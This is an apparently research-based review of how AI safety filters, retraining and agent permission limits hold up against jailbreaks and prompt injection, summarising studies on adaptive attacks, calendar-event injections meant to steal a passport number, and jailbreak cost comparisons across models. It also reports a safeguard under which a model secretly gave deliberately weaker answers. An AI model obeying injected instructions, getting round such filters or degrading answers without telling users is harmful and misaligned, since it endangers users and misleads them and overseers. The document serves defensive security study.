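Testing whether patches for known techniques help with later ones requires following the same filter through several patches. Ming, Chen and colleagues did this in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), using a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. Between April and June 2026, they patched it against six threats that had got past it in customers' traffic. Three were new techniques: rewriting in classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols. The other three were subjects that the filter's training had not covered.

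For each patch, staff collected at least 30 examples, and language models turned these into about 4,000 training prompts. Half of the prompts were harmless. When a patch targeted a new technique, the harmless prompts had the same form as the attacks, so the filter couldn't succeed by blocking, for example, everything in classical Chinese. The system kept all the prompts that the current filter got wrong or was unsure about, plus some of the easy ones, and retrained the filter on these and the data from earlier patches. Each patch took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, so not every filter takes the weeks that Anthropic needed to narrow its biology filter.

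Ming and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which counts both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 100 × 2C / (2C + B + M),

where C is the number of harmful prompts the filter caught, B the number of harmless prompts it blocked and M the number of harmful prompts it missed. A perfect filter scores 100.

| Threat, in order of patching | Original filter | Just before its own patch | Just after its own patch |
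|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Across the last five threats, all the earlier patches together raised a threat's score by about 7 points on average, while its own patch raised it by about 36. Patches helped little even on related threats. For example, the patch for misinformation about territory slightly lowered the score for misinformation about physical harm, from 71.3 to 70.0.

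The patches carried over to other versions of the same technique. Ming and colleagues also tested the filter on attacks they reproduced from other researchers' papers and left out of the training data. Patching raised the score from 74.8 to 94.0 for classical Chinese, from 88.6 to 98.0 for role-play and from 77.3 to 92.4 for mathematical symbols. These results are useful outside evidence because Sangfor employees helped write the study and the main tests came from the company's own customers.

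The role-play patch mainly stopped the filter from blocking harmless prompts. The original filter caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the patch, it caught 98% of harmful prompts and blocked fewer than 2% of harmless ones. A patch for a reworded attack doesn't have to increase refusals if the developer includes enough harmless prompts in the same form.

In the same period, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The models that generate the training prompts are weak in such languages, so the method works poorly where the developer can't produce good variants.

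### Filters and models on equal terms

None of these studies trained a filter and a model on the same examples and then tested both on the same rewordings. Peng and colleagues changed only the wrapper, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed only the weights. Yeo and colleagues compared retraining with filters, but they used ready-made filters that had not been trained on the examples used to retrain the models.

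Both kinds of patch worked at the second level. The fine-tuned filter stopped more than 99% of familiar attacks with new requests, and the retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped nearly all of them once refusals made up at least 5% of its training data. The filter seems to have had fewer side effects, but Peng and colleagues measured those on ordinary conversations, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion used borderline requests, which are much easier to refuse by mistake. At the third level, Ming and colleagues' results cover only a filter, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't test their retrained model on any technique other than changing the tense.

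A fair comparison would give both patches the same examples and adjust them to refuse the same share of harmless requests, then test them at all three levels. Researchers could do this cheaply with open models. Until they do, there is no good basis for saying whether filters or weight updates generalise further.

Whether a patch uses a filter or changes the weights may also matter less than other choices. Alderete and colleagues tested a general-purpose model about 20 times larger than the trained filters, giving it instructions but no special training. It scored 77.7% on the collection with jailbreaks, while the trained filters scored between 54.5% and 69.6%. All of the filters beat the larger model on prompts similar to their training data, but they also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with under 3% for the larger model. The larger model came from another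 family, and its original training may have included the test prompts, so size may not fully explain the difference. Still, a small filter can fit its training examples closely and do worse than a general model on other prompts.

A filter can check either the question or the answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that rejecting harmful answers is easier than anticipating every way of asking for them. Checking the answer helps only if the attacker disguises the question but not the answer.

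## Which patches hold when the attacker adapts to them?

Most patches look much weaker once an attacker can study them and try again. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, nine in the wrapper and three trained into the weights. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences that have done better in other tests mostly look for an exact string in the answer or restrict what the model can do, rather than trying to recognise an attack.

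### Twelve defences under attack

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles tasks such as reading email and booking travel. The attacker can add text to something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry, and succeeds if the agent follows the attacker's instructions. AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack text, which many developers had used to test their defences.

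Nasr and colleagues replaced the fixed text with an automated search. One language model proposed attack texts, the researchers ran the agent on them, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. The first model then used earlier attempts and their scores to write new attacks, for up to 800 tries per case. For some defences, the team instead used reinforcement learning, which also updates the attacking model's weights based on the results. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents by hand while watching the agents' reasoning and actions.

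The table shows eight of the defences:

- Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- MetaSecAlign is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, retrained to ignore instructions in the material it reads.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.
- MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from the material it read.

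The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro except where the table names Llama.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
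| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Second run | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| None (Llama) | – | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama) | Weights | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The researchers tested the other four defences on different sets of tasks. RPO, a safety prompt its developers had optimised against known attacks, failed on 98% of harmful requests. Circuit breakers, which had completely stopped the past-tense attack on one Llama model in Park and colleagues' tests, failed on all of them. StruQ, another method that trains a model to ignore instructions in its data, failed in every case. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading suspicious text. The attackers got past it and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

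The 12 defences were tested in different ways, so we can't use these numbers to rank them. Filters and retraining both failed, so the results don't show that either is better. Retraining Llama cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but it cut the adaptive attack's rate only from 100% to 96%. It also raised the attacker's median number of tries from 14 to 37. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

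When a fixed attack rarely succeeds, the defence may have little to do with it. For spotlighting, Nasr and colleagues cite a success rate as low as 1%, which the adaptive search raised to 99%. That 1% comes from adding spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which alone had already reduced the rate to 5%. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the fixed attack had a 0% success rate, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time.

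The researchers conclude that prompt defences make a model no more robust. This fits their results for three of the four models they tested, but with GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Results varied a lot between runs of the search, so some of this drop may be due to chance, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss.

### How much help the attackers had

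The attackers had some advantages that a criminal might lack. When they attacked a filter, they could see its confidence score as well as its verdict, so they knew when a failed attempt had come close. Some also knew how the defence worked. Against MELON on Llama, the search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with it. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little, but most attacks would still have worked.

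The search was allowed up to 800 tries but rarely needed them all. In the table, the median successful attack took between 13 and 46 tries. Limiting how often an unknown user can query the system might therefore stop some attacks, but the limit would have to be strict. It also wouldn't stop an attacker from practising on a private copy of the same product.

The human contestants collectively did better than the search. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most individual attempts failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with a prompt defence or PromptGuard, only 0.2% to 1.3% of submissions succeeded, but a defence with such a low rate can still fail when many people attack it.

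Three of the four filters were small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial product whose design Google doesn't publish. None of the 12 defences was a large filter like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. That system withstood thousands of hours of paid attacks, although outside experts eventually broke related versions. The results are therefore good evidence that small prompt-injection filters fail against adaptive attackers, but weaker evidence about the largest filters that AI companies build to block weapons-related requests.

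### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Google DeepMind had published similar findings about its own model in May 2025. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks meant to steal a user's passport number. The attacker shares a calendar event containing hidden instructions. If the attack works, Gemini copies the number into the event, where the attacker can read it.

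The researchers added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. They tested each defence first with attacks developed against the undefended model, the best of which had worked 100% of the time on that model, and then with new attacks developed with the defence in place. The table shows the highest success rate among three automated attack methods.

| Defence | Attack developed without the defence | Attack developed against it |
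|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 68% | 98% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 82% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77% | 95% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 6% | 11% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 99.8% | 75% |
| Model checks for an attack itself | 44% | 66% |
| Filter that sees the retrieved text and the response | 68% | 15% |
| Filter that sees the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3% |

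Two of the filters scored better against the adaptive attack than against the older one. An attacker who knew about these filters could still use the older attack, so the more realistic figures for them are 99.8% and 68%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defences gave the adaptive attack's search poor feedback, so it got stuck even though successful attacks existed.

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the search for attacks was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a newer way of training agents to resist prompt injection, reports trying an adaptive attack, but in most configurations the search never had a success to learn from. The paper doesn't count this as robustness and claims only that the method resists static attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier warning from image recognition, where researchers in 2020 broke 13 defences that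 their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks.

The most successful defence in the Gemini tests is a filter that compares the user's request with the action Gemini is about to take, without seeing the attacker's text. If the user asked for a summary of a meeting and Gemini tries to edit the event, the mismatch is obvious, however persuasive the hidden instructions were. The filter is less useful when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. If a user tells Gemini to forward work emails, an attacker may only need to change the address. The filter could also block harmless actions that look unrelated to the request, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

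The warning also worked, but it told Gemini not to reveal private information, which would be a nuisance for a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent. The warning's position seems to have mattered, because a description of attacks with examples did much worse when the researchers placed it before the retrieved text. Shi and colleagues think the warning and the filters probably fit this simple test too closely and might struggle with attacks that take several steps.

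### Retraining Gemini

Google DeepMind also trained Gemini 2.5 itself to resist attacks. The researchers generated thousands of successful attacks on simulated conversations and paired them with responses that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. To get these responses, they ran the model with the warning in place and discarded any that still followed the attacker. They also used reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability.

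The success rate of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% on a set of 1,799 prompts. The test used tools that were not in the training data, so the improvement carried over to new situations. Based on this test alone, a company might have announced a large reduction in risk.

The results were less encouraging for new attacks developed against Gemini 2.5. On email, a tool included in the training, the strongest attack succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0. On the calendar, which the training had left out, it still succeeded 94.6% of the time, down from 100%. The training worked much better against a different attack, which adds strings of odd-looking tokens. That attack's success rate on the calendar fell from 98.6% to 0%.

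The two models differ in more than this training. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have made it easier to manipulate in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. The training may therefore have helped more than the results show.

When the researchers added the warning to the retrained model, the strongest calendar attack succeeded 6.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning. This is some evidence that the two repairs work better together, but the researchers don't report how Gemini 2.5 would have done with the warning and no special training.

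### Attackers with smaller budgets

Even an attacker with few resources can do much better by revising an attack than by reusing a fixed text. Ma and colleagues gave a language model six rounds to revise each attack. The model was told how often each version had worked, but not the filter's score or which defence the agent used. On GPT-4o mini, this raised the success rate from 0% to 28% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. With no defence, the attack succeeded 52.4% of the time.

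These rates are much lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported, but they had a bigger budget and attacked different models. PIGuard might be worth using against an attacker who gives up after six rounds, if users can tolerate it disrupting some tasks.

The attack's success also depended on the user's request. Some requests fully specify the action, such as saving a particular postal address. Others let material the agent has yet to read determine what it does, as when a user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard, the attack succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% of the time on open-ended ones. A malicious item on a to-do list can look like any other item, so a filter may have nothing suspicious to detect. Better training data would not entirely solve this, because the same words could be a legitimate instruction from one author and an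 attack from another.

Newer models are harder to attack, but not immune. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack leading models in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt, but 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 adaptive rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Opus and only 7% on GPT-5.4. A model that does well on average can therefore still have a serious weakness in the particular task a business wants it to do.

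### An exact check in program code

The strongest claim for a patch in the wrapper comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt and told a language model to extract them. The attacking model wrote ten prompts per round and learned from the replies. Both the chatbot and the attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks.

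They scored each leak from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and less for the chatbot's name or passages from its instructions. After 25 rounds, none of the defences in the table below had reached 0.9, the score for leaking all three secrets.

| Defence | Round in which the leak score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening of user prompts | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
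| Written ranking of instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Exact check on the answer | Not in 500 rounds |
| All of these combined | Not in 500 rounds |

The exact check is a few lines of ordinary code that compare the chatbot's answer with the system prompt and block the answer if they find a match. The chatbot leaked nothing with either the exact check alone or the combination, in three runs of 500 rounds for each setup. Deep and colleagues count 15,000 attacks in these tests, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

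The experiment recorded zero leaks in 15,000 attacks, which shows that the filter reliably blocked exact copies of the secrets but not that it prevented every leak. The scoring also looked for exact matches, so a secret given away in encoded or reworded form would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss such leaks.

Another of their results weakens the case against the other defences. When the researchers removed the exact check from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but no leak scored above 0.1. A complete secret would have scored at least 0.3, so by the study's own measure the remaining defences protected all three secrets. Deep and colleagues work with Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

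The argument for exact checks is still sound. A developer knows the login token, so a program can search for it without judging what the answer means. An attacker may persuade the model to reveal the token, but persuasion has no effect on a string comparison. A model can explain how to make a poison in countless ways and in many languages, so a filter for harmful advice has to judge the meaning of an answer. That requires a trained classifier, and an attacker can search for its mistakes.

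Even a secret is easy to detect only when the model copies it exactly. Leaving the secret out of the prompt and letting separate code use it when needed is safer, as Deep and colleagues also recommend, because the model can't reveal a secret it never received.

### Limits on what an agent may do

Developers can apply the same idea to an agent's actions. Code outside the model can check whether a payment goes to an approved account, even though it can't tell whether an email is meant to manipulate the agent. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare prompt injection with an older problem in databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and databases ran them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so the database treated that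 text only as data. Ordinary language doesn't separate instructions from data as cleanly, so developers limit the agent's actions instead.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known system of this kind. It plans the agent's actions from the user's request, before untrusted text can influence the plan. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the plan has no step for sending email, and nothing in the message can add one. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks both before the agent acts.

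According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. Its developers showed two ways information could still leak indirectly. The reduction in completed tasks can be larger in other settings. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models.

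Progent is less restrictive. It checks each action against rules, written by a language model, about which tools the agent may use and how. On GPT-4o mini, it held the success rate of Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack to 7.7% and reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. It also did well when users left the choice of action open, because its rules for such requests often allowed the agent only to read. DRIFT, which also limits actions, uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. The adaptive attack raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%. Ma and colleagues found their attack generally more effective against systems that rely on a learned component while the agent is working.

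Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote to get past it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, they tried only one handwritten attack, and they admit that its disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey it. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own products on this approach.

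Permission limits haven't faced the same large-scale attacks as filters. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their study because attacks on most of the chosen tasks were certain to fail. That counts strongly in favour of these systems, but it leaves them untested at that scale on the tasks where they are most vulnerable. These are tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads, for example by adding a meeting to a calendar when an email proposes one. A system can ask the user to approve each such action, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading.

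Permission limits also don't prevent harmful text. An injected instruction can still make an agent write a misleading summary, and a user who wants help with a weapon needs only an answer from the model. The limits are therefore a good fix for agents that send money or delete files, but they can't replace filters and refusal training against misuse.

### What a second layer adds

Many developers combine several imperfect defences. Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

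P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the two layers' mistakes are independent, the share is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The table shows how this share rises as their mistakes overlap more.

| Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (the same mistakes) | 10% |

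Two filters trained on similar collections of known attacks will probably share many mistakes. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against several filters combined. Different kinds of defence should share fewer mistakes, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they paired a probe on the model's activations with a separate filter.

Even if the layers are truly independent, the success rate per attempt understates the risk when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure could need far fewer attempts, because they can find a way past the first layer and reuse it while working on the second.

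Repeated attacks on a model are not independent of one another. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have been about 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. Some cases evidently resist many more attempts than others. A developer therefore can't calculate the long-run risk from the success rate of a single attempt, and has to measure it by attacking the whole system repeatedly.

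A second layer of defense helps most when an attack that gets past the first doesn't also work against the second. For example, if hidden instructions get past a filter on incoming text, the action they call for must still pass a permission check that doesn't use that text. The extra layer also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users. If each of two layers blocks a different 2% of these requests, together they block 4%.

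## Where does a blocked failure reappear?

A blocked failure can reappear under another wording, as a different harm, in another model, or as interference with harmless requests. Moves to different harms or models are hard to observe because nobody can follow an attacker from one product to the next, so the best evidence comes from running the same attacks on several models. Evidence about the effect on harmless users is more direct, mainly because many outsiders tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and published how often its filters interfered with their requests.

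### Identical attacks on four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the research nonprofit FAR.AI on the flagship models of four companies. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks. More than 100 million combinations were possible, and the researchers tried 1,000 random ones and 500 hand-picked by an experienced red-teamer.

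The attacks had 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half had an explicit harmful purpose, and the rest were requests for technical details that have little legitimate use.

To save money, the researchers tested the combinations in three rounds. A combination first had to work on four of eight goals in an area, then on half of another 24. They tested the remaining combinations on all 72 goals and counted one as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them in at least one area. Anthropic's bounty programmes used a stricter standard.

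| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The expert's combinations were universal 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini. The totals are probably too low, because the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successes that human graders found but counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

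The $58 and $278 are what the researchers spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This doesn't work when they found none, so the $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If a share p of all combinations were universal, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This chance is about 5% when p is 0.3%, so the researchers could be 95% confident that the true share was at most 0.3%. They used that rate to estimate the cost of finding one success. The bound applies to someone who draws at random from the same pool with the same tools. An attacker with a better method might pay much less.

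The dollar figures also depend on how one calculates them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24. The technical report has a second estimate of $206 for the same safeguards, which allows for near-duplicates among the successes and for the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

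Timm and colleagues used only static attacks because they considered adaptive ones too expensive to run at this scale. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood common, publicly known techniques, but they weren't tested against the kind of adaptive search that broke most of the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues attacked.

### Other harms

Without a jailbreak, the four models looked almost equally safe. The researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times in plain words. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

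They also recorded how often a company's system blocked a plain request before the model wrote anything, which roughly shows which areas the filters covered. The table averages the two kinds of request and lists the result beside the second cost estimate for the two models that broke.

| Area | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok 4.5, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | Claude Fable 5, blocked |
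|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | none found | 99% | none found | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% | 100% |

On Grok and Gemini, biology was the only area where a filter blocked most plain requests, and the only one where the random search found no universal jailbreak. The filters rarely blocked requests for help with a bomb. Blocking only some requests seems to have helped little, since Grok's system blocked 39% of plain chemical requests and chemistry was still its easiest area to jailbreak.

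GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit this pattern. Its system blocked few chemical or explosives requests in advance, yet no combination of attacks was universal for those requests. The model's own refusals or later checks on its answers must have stopped the attacks, so defences other than an early filter can work.

The models' apparent strength on biology may come partly from the grading. The automated graders missed a third of the successful biological attacks that human graders found. If they missed a third of every jailbreak combination's successes, one that always worked would score 67%, below the 75% bar. But they also missed 27% of the successes on explosives, where both models still had universal jailbreaks, so the grading probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

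A model without universal jailbreaks can still give dangerous answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. The highest success rate was 88%.

FAR.AI's comparison of two versions of Grok comes closest to a before-and-after test. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. The number stayed about the same or rose in the other four areas, so whatever the developer did about biology had not carried over to them. The random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

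The comparison doesn't show that the repair in biology made the other areas worse. Grok 4.3 and 4.5 are different models, and the researchers tested each one's weights and wrapper together. The improvement could have come from a new filter, training, or both, and the losses elsewhere could have an unrelated cause. The results also show which companies' products were easy to break, but not whether filters or retraining made the others hard to break.

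Protection was also uneven in other tests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, reported that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers reasonably put the most work into preventing the worst harms, so a good result on biological weapons is weak evidence of protection against other harms.

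The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It tested two of the chatbots on a home-made bomb attack and the other two on a physical attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that testers got past the safeguards and obtained a feasible plan, including targets, timing and methods, from every chatbot in under 12 hours. The office did not publish which chatbot produced which plan. None of the plans involved biology or hacking, the two areas in which developers have invested most.

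### What remains behind the filter

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November 2026. One test, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), asked for help in evading screening. Versions with all the production safeguards refused every request, but an early version with the biological filters switched off rarely refused.

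Outsiders testing only the finished product could not have seen that the model itself would answer most of these requests, because the filters stopped them all. Earlier models had refused such requests even without filters, so the model's own safeguards had weakened between releases. If the filters had failed, or if OpenAI had used the model somewhere without them, the failure would have reappeared.

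SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated version without filters refused every request on the same test, though a patch usually does well on the test that exposed the failure. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI made the repair. SecureBio describes all the versions it tested as sharing one underlying checkpoint (one saved set of weights), so the repair may not have involved retraining.

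### Other models

FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. FAR.AI didn't follow any real attackers, so its work doesn't show how often they switch models, give up, or get caught by a company while still trying.

Its researchers did switch models themselves. They used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, to help write the harmful goals. They also chose open models to rate the goals because commercial models often refused. Their purpose was legitimate, but a criminal could switch models in the same way.

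People blocked by another model's safeguards can easily switch to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked without changes. Because the model's weights are public, a patch to its filters or system prompt reaches only the people who use the developer's own service.

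If every model were equally useful to an attacker, the cost of an attack would be that of the cheapest model:

C = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ).

With FAR.AI's averages for the four commercial models, C is $58. Making Gemini as hard to break as Fable 5, or making Fable 5 even harder to break, would leave C at $58, because the attacker would use Grok. Making Grok as hard to break as Fable 5 instead would raise C only to $278, the cost of breaking Gemini.

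But models are not equally useful. Anthropic built Fable 5's filters because it believes the model can give an attacker help that no other source can. For a task that only Fable 5 can do, the minimum covers only that model, so the attacker faces its full defences. A filter therefore protects most when its model is well ahead of competitors, and less once a poorly defended model catches up. The formula also leaves out that switching models takes time and gives more companies a chance to notice the attacker.

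Models still differed widely in their resistance to attacks in late 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a public contest in November in which 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of 24 models, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. On Gray Swan's own test of biological safeguards, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are per attempt, so they aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

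### Fable 5's first three weeks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with some filters removed. Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the system told the user. Anthropic reported that an outside bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

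*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes another safeguard, disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. When Fable 5 detected certain requests about developing advanced AI, it would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with the company on safety. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

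A share of 0.03% is small, but users had good reason to object. Someone who receives a weak answer can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or a filter has misjudged the request, so they can't report the mistake. Outsiders can't count such mistakes either. Hiding blocks has some defensive value because attackers learn from every visible refusal, but it is worse for people whom the filter flags by mistake.

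The safeguard stayed in place after it was made visible. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought the company should stop restricting these requests altogether.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user's access to both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

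According to Anthropic, the order came after the government learned of a report from Amazon. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied with the order, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) it disagreed that a narrow bypass was a good reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

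Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker only what other products already offered.

The company still trained a new filter, the one that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Users had been without it for almost three weeks, after having it for only three days. A legal order caused the outage, not the filter, but the outage was by far the largest harm to ordinary users from this failure.

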